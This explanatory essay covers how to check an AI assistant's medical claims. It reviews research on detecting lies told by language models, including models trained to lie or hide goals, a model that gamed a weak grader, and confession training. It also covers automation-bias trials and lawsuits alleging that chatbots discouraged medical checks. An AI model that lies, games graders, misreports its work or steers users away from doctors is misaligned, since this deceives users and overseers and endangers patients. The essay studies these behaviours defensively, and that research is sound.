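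The woman could do the same by hand with the study that the assistant cited. She could ask it in separate conversations how many patients the study followed, in which country and for how long. If the assistant said 2,300 patients in one conversation and 800 in the next, that would be a strong hint that nobody had carried out the study.

The method cannot detect a lie that the assistant tells consistently. The company's instruction is present in every conversation, so all ten answers would be "cancer" and the entropy would be 0, the same as if the assistant were honest and certain. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover lies told in pursuit of a reward, or errors that a model repeats because it learned them in training. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the research, says the paper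 covers only "one little corner" of the problem.

### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for a sign of lying that does not depend on the answer changing. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some were about lying in general, some were factual and some were nearly nonsensical, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. They reset the conversation after each question. A simple statistical model then estimated from the pattern of answers whether the earlier statement was a lie.

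They trained this detector only on lies GPT-3.5 told on request, but it also worked on other models and on lies models told to make a sale. They could not fully explain why. Newer tests are less encouraging. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, a version of the method did well on lies researchers had requested but did no better than guessing on lies they had trained into a model.

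### Rewarding a model for confessing

A developer can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a separate message tells it to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

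During training, a grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward from cheating and is also rewarded for confessing.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why confessions should favour honesty even if the model can fool the grader. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat. Cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but an honest admission can point to the cheat itself. Honesty earns more reward if the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time.

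One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained the model to write sentences with exact word counts, using a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly missed the errors. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all its failures.

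OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all runs in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher, unless the model misbehaved in every run. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

OpenAI calls its work on confessions a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Almost all the missed cases occurred because the model was genuinely confused, for example when it had not realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the developer asks about but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Training also seemed to make confessions worse in a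 test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the cases counted as misses in that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

The woman probably could not request a confession, because the request comes as a system message, which a company normally controls. A confession also reports whether the assistant followed its instructions, not whether its answer was true, so an alarming answer would comply if the company had told the assistant to alarm users. The confession is also supposed to cover unstated requirements, which might include honesty towards the user, but OpenAI's published account does not describe testing a case like hers.

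### Anthropic's comparison of methods

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues compared many methods on five sets of lies by Claude models. The first set came from the model that needed a password, the second from the model that obeyed instructions in a cipher, and the third from MASK. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when the user hinted at a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's wifi password. In the fifth, a model hid a goal it had learned in earlier training, which was to exploit the biases of the program that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes that did not call for it.

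The methods could not use labelled examples from the five sets, which makes the test more realistic.

Without help, the models were honest in 27% of cases on average. This figure is low because of how the cases were chosen, with one set containing only questions that the model had answered wrongly under pressure. Wang and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated examples of honesty in situations that encouraged deception. In one example, a car company's assistant has instructions to play down safety problems, and the honest response reveals them. This training raised the average to 52%. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%, the highest of any combination.

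To detect lies, they showed each model a transcript and asked it to score how likely the transcript was to contain a false statement. The average AUROC was 0.82, and the honesty training and prompt raised it to 0.88. As in the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, quoting the transcript worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same chat. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity, or pushing that activity towards honesty, did little or nothing to improve lie detection.

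The score of 0.82 is surprising because three of the five sets came from models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something. These models usually still identified their false statements when shown them in a separate context. Wang and colleagues consider this some evidence that lies maintained in every context may not arise easily. However, they did not try hard to train a model to maintain its lies in every context, and such a model could be much harder to catch.

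Hopkins and colleagues tried to improve on simple questioning with specialised training. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models and trained Google's Gemma models to recognise half the types of lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple questions and no such training. Some of the lies were easy to detect, though, because the liar had an explicit instruction to lie, and any detector that can see the instruction can use it to identify the lie.

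About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case, so a detector may have learned partly from honest confusion mislabelled as lying.

### Probes

All the methods so far rely on what the model writes. A probe reads its internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in many successive layers. A simple probe takes the activations *a* from one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight *w*, and adds the results:

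suspicion score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*</sub>

The probe flags a statement if its score exceeds a threshold. To find the weights used to calculate the score, researchers need labelled examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. Researchers give a model the same sentence twice, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the", once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once as a deceptive one. They leave out the last few words, which would make the sentence true or false, so that the probe has to learn from the intention to deceive.

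Probes take little compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. But they require access to the model's internals, so the woman would depend on the company, or an outside auditor with the same access, to run them.

### Why probes miss new kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test whether a detector that works on one kind of lie also works on others. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. Their paper, *The Geometry of Lies*, reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of these datasets when they were allowed to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

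In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although they have shown that they know it. The benchmark's probe for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies. A similar probe on a later layer had an AUROC of 0.94 but flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold. A user therefore needs both a probe that ranks lies well and a threshold that works on new material.

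Several studies have found reasons for these failures:

- **The probe learns the wording.** *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that a probe may confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity.
- **Lies differ from one another.** Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance. Their standard probe averaged 0.689 on ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, with hindsight, raised the average to 0.797. In real use, somebody would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.
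- **The examples have wrong labels.** In one dataset that *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines, the model failed to lie in 29% to 41% of the examples in which it had an instruction to do so. Asked for a false answer about which mammal builds a lodge, one model still said the beaver.
- **The setting changes.** *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on role-play and attributes their differences mainly to the training data. A probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle in a chat.

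Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate a model's knowledge from its wording. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after each one. The difference in the model's average activity between the two sets gave them a direction that should indicate whether the model knows the answer. They tested it on 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The direction had an AUROC of 0.79, while nearly all random directions scored at most 0.73. The method is promising and did better on Mistral, but the result was marginal on Qwen and absent on Gemma.

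Lies that come from training are another weak point. Cooney and colleagues argue that many earlier tests used models that may not have been lying, because training had changed their beliefs or taught them a reflex. They therefore trained models whose hidden beliefs also affected other tasks. One model, which had learned that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French but denied knowing her gender when asked.

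Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. Written reasoning is not guaranteed to show what a model represents as true.

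Across 31 models, all the detectors in this study worked better on more capable models, but only when the models were instructed to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources detected sabotage effectively, which suggests that broader training data may help. However, Hopkins and colleagues found that adding more types of lie to the training data did not help their trained detectors recognize new types.

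Direct questioning still performs well compared with other ways of detecting lies. In July 2026, 19 teams competed for a month to build the best lie detector in Aletheia's Quest, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. Al Zami and colleagues report that in the final test for detectors with access to a model's internals, the winning method used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

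### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's statements are lies, and a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of the other statements. Out of 10,000 statements:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Other statements | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

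Only 120 of the 610 flagged statements (20%) are lies. Among the 9,390 that pass, 80 are lies (0.9%). A flag raises the probability of a lie from 2% to 20%, and a pass lowers it to 0.9%. This could help an auditor decide what to read first but would not justify accusing the assistant of lying.

The 5% false-alarm rate is realistic. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary requests, though some of those answers contained inaccuracies. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more lies. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. In the example, a detector with those rates would catch 94 of the 200 lies and miss 106. It would also flag 98 other statements, so about half its alarms would be correct.

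The woman has more reason for suspicion than a 2% rate implies. Before she heard "cancer", she thought there was a 20% chance that the company had told the assistant to say it whatever its own reading was. If it had, the assistant would be lying only when its own reading was that she did not have cancer. Given the assistant's error rates, there is about a 22% chance that the answer she heard was a lie. The next table shows how a detector's result would change her beliefs.

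| Result | Chance that the answer was a lie | Chance that she has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 22% | 55% |
| The detector above flags the answer | 77% | 17% |
| The detector above passes it | 10% | 63% |
| A perfect detector flags it | 100% | 1% |
| A perfect detector passes it | 0% | 70% |

The same detector is much more informative about this statement than about a random one, because she already had a specific reason to suspect it. An alarm would be particularly useful, since it would suggest that the assistant's own reading was reassuring. But these figures hold only if the detector works on this kind of lie, and the evidence on probes suggests that it might not.

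Even a perfect lie detector could not raise her belief above 70%, because 30% of a sincere assistant's "cancer" answers are honest errors. No lie detector would flag these errors, because they match what the assistant represents as true.

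## Mistakes people make when they check an AI's claim

A check helps only if the person uses its result well. People sometimes drop a correct judgement because a machine gives a different answer, or keep a wrong one when the machine is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or against one's own correct judgement.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this leads to errors. A person may adopt a wrong answer, as the woman would if she believed the assistant's claim that harmless cysts were cancer. A person may also overlook something because the system never mentioned it. If the assistant says nothing about infections, she and her doctor may not consider one.

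Most of the trials tested doctors, who know far more medicine than she does.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

Training people to be critical of AI is one possible safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

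Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

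These averages understate the harm done by the flawed advice, because they include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may have been even larger.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

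An earlier trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include such a group. Physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Again, both groups had received training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they also ignored or missed some of its good advice.

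A warning attached to each answer may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put errors into three of its six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three models from different families rated the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points.

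The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers planted the errors and the three models were not especially likely to share them. The models would probably miss more of ChatGPT's own mistakes, since different models often make the same ones.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes, and a run of correct answers can make them less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very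 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Even if the woman's assistant has explained ten routine blood tests correctly, she should be careful not to trust its reading of her scan report for that reason. Asking for an explanation may not protect her either. Bokov and colleagues cite a trial in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation.

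### Advice that helps on average

AI advice can lead people to change some correct answers to wrong ones and still do more good than harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which looks up medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

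Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when a cited source seemed to support it. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

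These last groups are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But some answers that appeared to be supported were wrong, and a person who finds the claim on a cited page may stop looking for errors.

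Whether this degree of reliance is safe depends on the adviser. Suppose a person who is right 70.8% of the time follows advice at the rates Chanda and colleagues found, and makes mistakes unrelated to the adviser's. If the adviser is right a share *a* of the time, the change in the person's accuracy is roughly

0.292 × 0.643 × *a* − 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − *a*)

The first part measures how many wrong answers the advice corrects, and the second measures how many right answers it spoils. The two are equal when *a* is about 57%, so advice raises the person's accuracy only if the adviser is right more often than that. An assistant that says "cancer" to every woman with spots on the liver is right only 30% of the time, so at these rates of reliance it would lower the person's accuracy from 71% to about 59%. Habits that help people with an honest assistant can therefore make them less accurate when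 the assistant is deceptive.

### How far a number moves people

With a forecast such as the 60%, people can move part of the way towards the machine's answer. Researchers measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman first guesses that she has a 30% chance of dying within two years, reads the assistant's estimate of 60%, and settles on 45%. The weight she gives its estimate is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the estimate, and 1 that she adopted it. According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent. The woman has reason to doubt that the advice is well intentioned, so she should move less than halfway.

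Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. They had limited time for half the images.

The AI system improved the experts' overall performance, but they reversed correct assessments after seeing wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since people don't always give the same answer when they judge the same image twice.

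The AI system's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the system and led to larger errors. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the system less.

### Rejecting a correct warning

People can also trust a machine too little, particularly when it accuses someone of lying. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people read accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, some true and others containing lies. Each account came with a verdict of "truthful" or "deceptive" and a confidence level, supposedly from an AI lie detector. The researchers set the detector's accuracy at 54% for some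 participants and 89% for others, and told each group its figure.

Participants rightly followed the accurate detector more. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially if the verdict was "deceptive". Their involvement either worsened the detector's results or made no difference.

This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because people who usually give moderate ratings will be furthest from the most extreme verdicts. That would not explain why people resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, assume by default that others are honest, and hesitate to call someone a liar.

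The lies in this experiment came from people, so the results may not carry over to chatbots, which people don't need to worry about insulting. If they do carry over, a lie detector might not help the woman. As calculated earlier, an alarm from a fairly good detector should lower her belief that she has cancer from 55% to 17%, but her belief will stay at 55% if she ignores the alarm because the assistant has always seemed honest.

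### Who should judge first

Common advice is to write down one's own judgement before reading the machine's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the trial, 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis, and could then revise.

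| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then own answer | 85% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 10 points or more. Physicians who saw the AI system's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

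The trial therefore does not support the idea that people answer more accurately if they write down their own judgement first. However, the AI system scored close to 90% on its own, so physicians had more to gain than to lose by deferring to it. Deferring to an assistant that is deceptive or worse than the person using it would lower the score.

When physicians pasted in their answers, the AI system tended to repeat them, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI system's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not. The physicians who went first may therefore have received less of a second opinion, so the order of work itself may not explain the difference between the two groups.

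Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulations with 61 published hospital cases and eight models, run at various settings. They compared each model's answers to the cases with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. The models named the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the list included it, partly by copying, and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out.

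GPT-4o lost 29.8 points of accuracy after seeing a misleading list, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The researchers tried telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered much of the lost accuracy.

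The woman should therefore write her judgement down but keep it out of the chat. If she has to mention a suspicion, she can say she is unsure of it. Even if the note doesn't make her more accurate, it shows her how far the assistant has moved her judgement. She has already read the diagnosis, so she can do this only with the assistant's next answer, but her doctor can still do it with both.

### What a conversation leaves out

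A model that answers correctly on its own may still fail to help the person who asks. Lopez and colleagues note that this may happen when lay users assess medical scenarios. In an Oxford University study in *Nature Medicine* (2026), members of the public received such scenarios and consulted AI tools about them. They identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to an emergency department, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

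Much of the loss occurred before the model answered. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, according to Nature Asia (2026). Two participants described the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition, but only one wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had. The AI tool told that person to go to the emergency department at once, and told the other to take aspirin and stay at home.

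Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, told KIOS that people do not know what to tell the model, whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. The models also contributed to the failures by sometimes giving misleading or incorrect information. OpenAI objects that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and says it has since addressed some of the concerns.

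The woman avoids part of this problem by sharing the full text of her scan report and blood results. But these documents may not mention a recent fever or a trip abroad, either of which could point to an infection rather than cancer. She can ask the assistant which other facts would change its answer and supply them.

### Feeling convinced

Talking to an AI system for longer may change a person's mind without giving them better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

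The strongest human opponents were 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

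The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information they can supply quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

These participants discussed political opinions, and changing an opinion is not necessarily a mistake. But the result gives the woman a reason to distrust feeling convinced. If an assistant could have persuaded her equally well that the spots on her liver were cysts, then her being persuaded that they were cancer is not evidence that they are.

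A person might resist better if she asked for short answers and took breaks between them. The experiment both slowed the AI system and shortened its messages, so it does not show which change mattered. Short answers could also leave out a warning she needs.

### A working order

The evidence suggests checking an AI system's claims in the following order. No trial tested the whole sequence, and some steps are only reasonable guesses.

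| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own judgement and how sure you are, and keep it out of the chat. | Partly tested | Models copy users' mistakes. Writing first did not make doctors more accurate. |
| 2. Share the original papers and all symptoms, then ask which further facts would change the answer. | Plausible | The Oxford study shows that people leave out vital details, but did not test this remedy. |
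| 3. Ask for a short answer with its main reasons. | Plausible | Shorter, slower messages were less persuasive. Nobody measured whether people then judged better. |
| 4. Open the cited source, and look for a reason why it might not apply. | Plausible | Physicians often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. |
| 5. Have models from other companies rate the answer before you decide. | Tested only in combination | Physicians scored 7.6 points higher with such ratings and a benchmark figure, but the errors were planted. |
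| 6. Decide in advance what you will do if a check raises an alarm. | Plausible | People tend to override confident accusations of lying. |
| 7. Take your time over the decision, then compare it with your first note. | Partly tested | Time pressure made pathologists rely more on AI. Nobody tested the comparison. |

At the last step, the woman should try to name the fact that changed her mind. A sentence she had overlooked in the scan report would be a good reason to change her first judgement. If she can only say that the assistant explained it well, she should go back to her note and ask somebody else.

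## How much to check, and what to do when checking is impossible

Opening a cited source takes the woman a few minutes, while a biopsy costs money, takes time to arrange and carries a small risk. Whether a check is worth doing depends on what she would do with the result.

### What a biopsy is worth

Suppose doctors have now found a tumour in her bowel and offered her drugs followed by an operation. The treatment could cure her if the cancer has not spread, but would do her no good if it has. (In reality, surgeons can sometimes cure bowel cancer that has spread to the liver.) To keep the earlier figures, suppose she still thinks there is a 70% chance that the spots on her liver are cancer.

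She can compare the two possible mistakes by giving each a loss. Giving up treatment that could have cured her costs 100 units, and going through the treatment for nothing costs 20. These numbers are illustrative. Without a biopsy, her expected losses are:

- if she gives up treatment: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- if she continues: 0.70 × 20 = 14

She should therefore continue, even though the cancer has probably spread. Giving up is the better choice only if she is more than 83% sure that it has.

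With a biopsy, she would give up treatment after a positive result and continue after a negative one. The biopsy detects 90% of cancers and clears 98% of people without cancer, so a false positive adds 0.30 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.6 to her expected loss, and a missed cancer adds 0.70 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.4. Her expected loss is then 2, down from 14 without the biopsy, so the biopsy is worth up to 12 units of money, time, pain and risk. If 16% of biopsies are inconclusive, as in Leipzig, and leave her belief unchanged, it is worth about 10.

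The same method puts a value on the other checks.

| Check | Expected loss afterwards | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – |
| Second opinion that repeats 60% of the assistant's false alarms | 14 | 0 |
| Second opinion with independent errors | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Biopsy | 2 | 12 |
| A perfect test | 0 | 14 |

The first of these second opinions is evidence, but it has no value for this decision. Agreement would raise her belief only to 79%, which is below 83%, and disagreement would lower it, so she would continue treatment either way. A check has value only if at least one possible result would change what she does. The last row gives an upper limit of 14 units on that value. She can rule out any check that would lose her more than that, even if she doesn't know how accurate it is.

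### When the losses change

Another patient might dread the treatment more or have less to lose by giving it up. In this table, the belief stays at 70% and only the losses change.

| Loss from giving up wrongly | Loss from continuing in vain | Better choice without a biopsy | Value of the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | Continue | 12 |
| 100 | 60 | Give up | 25.2 |
| 100 | 2 | Continue | 0.7 |
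| 20 | 20 | Give up | 4.5 |
| 2,500 | 20 | Continue | 0 |

If the treatment is harsh (the second row), the biopsy is worth twice as much, because either mistake would be serious. If the treatment is very mild (the third row), she may as well continue without testing.

In the last row, the stakes are highest, yet the biopsy is worth nothing. After a positive result, there is still about a 1% chance that she has no cancer in her liver. When wrongly giving up means a loss of 2,500 units, even that chance is too high, so she would continue whatever the result. She would need a more accurate test, or a second one whose errors are unrelated to the biopsy's.

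The value of the biopsy also depends on how sure she is beforehand. With the original losses, it is most valuable when she is about 83% sure, because she then has little reason to prefer either choice. It has no value if she starts below 10% or above 98%, because no result would change her decision.

A doctor can tell her what the treatment involves, but only she can decide how bad each outcome would be. She should not take that judgment from the assistant. It could change her decision by exaggerating the burden of treatment, without saying anything false about her liver.

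### When no check can be made in time

Suppose the treatment has to start on Monday and the biopsy result will take three weeks. She can start the drugs and stop if the result is positive. If three weeks of unnecessary drugs count as a loss of 3 units, her expected loss is about 3.9. That is much closer to the 2 she would face with an immediate result than to the 14 without one. Giving up on treatment now would be harder to undo, because the tumour might grow beyond cure. The plan works only if three weeks of the drugs do no lasting harm and she would in fact stop if the result is positive.

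She can also choose the option with the smaller loss if she turns out to be wrong. She could lose at most 20 units by continuing, but 100 by giving up. This comparison needs no probability, so she can use it even if she has no idea how far to trust the assistant. But it ignores good evidence. Even if she were 99% sure that the cancer had spread, she would still continue, with an expected loss of 19.8 units instead of 1 unit for giving up.

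The comparison is most useful for the 60% forecast, which no test can confirm. Making a will and seeing her family sooner are sensible whether she lives for two years or twenty. Selling her home to pay for a last journey makes sense only if the forecast is roughly right.

Finally, she should set a date to look again, and write down what would change her mind. She should keep to that date even if she has not got worse. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on behalf of Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT advised him in 2025 to rest in a recliner and suggested that his dizzy spells would count as serious only after eight to ten more. According to the complaint, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him about two weeks later, and his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. These claims are unproven.

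Along with a date, she needs a list of symptoms that would make her act sooner. Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, advises people to ask a chatbot for the warning signs that mean they should see someone. He also says they should never change, stop or double a medicine on its advice without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor.

### Pressure to act at once

Suppose the assistant tells the woman to cancel her treatment today and pay for the company's own programme without telling her doctor. Preventing a check often helps a dishonest adviser and seldom helps an honest one, so the pressure to act today without telling her doctor is evidence that the assistant is dishonest.

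After hearing "cancer", she thought there was a 37% chance that the company had told the assistant to say it whether or not it was true. If an assistant with that instruction is 20 times as likely to discourage checking as one without it, her suspicion should rise to 92%, and her belief that she has cancer in her liver should fall from 55% to 33%, close to the 30% she started with. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a factor of 5 would raise her suspicion to 75%.

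In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT discouraged two checks. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* says they claim it planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days and told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment. It also allegedly praised her for declining a blood test that could have measured the level of the drug. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), the chat logs show that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

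In an emergency, waiting to check an answer can itself cause harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a woman's sudden shortness of breath is caused by a blood clot in her lungs. If she has a clot, waiting a day does 1,000 units of harm. If she doesn't, an unnecessary trip to the emergency department does 10. The expected harm is 50 units for waiting and 9.5 for going, so she should go at once, even though she probably doesn't have a clot.

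A person can follow an AI system's advice to go to hospital on weak evidence, even if the advice is urgent, because staff there can test it and she can go home if they find nothing. She should demand strong evidence before following advice to cancel treatment and tell nobody, because doing so would keep her away from anyone who could test it.

In such cases, reassuring answers may need more checking than alarming ones, because waiting seems cautious but isn't. KIOS describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. One hypothetical patient had a life-threatening complication of diabetes and was close to respiratory failure, but the chatbot did not send them to the emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could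 wait in more complicated ones. OpenAI objects that the study does not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT.

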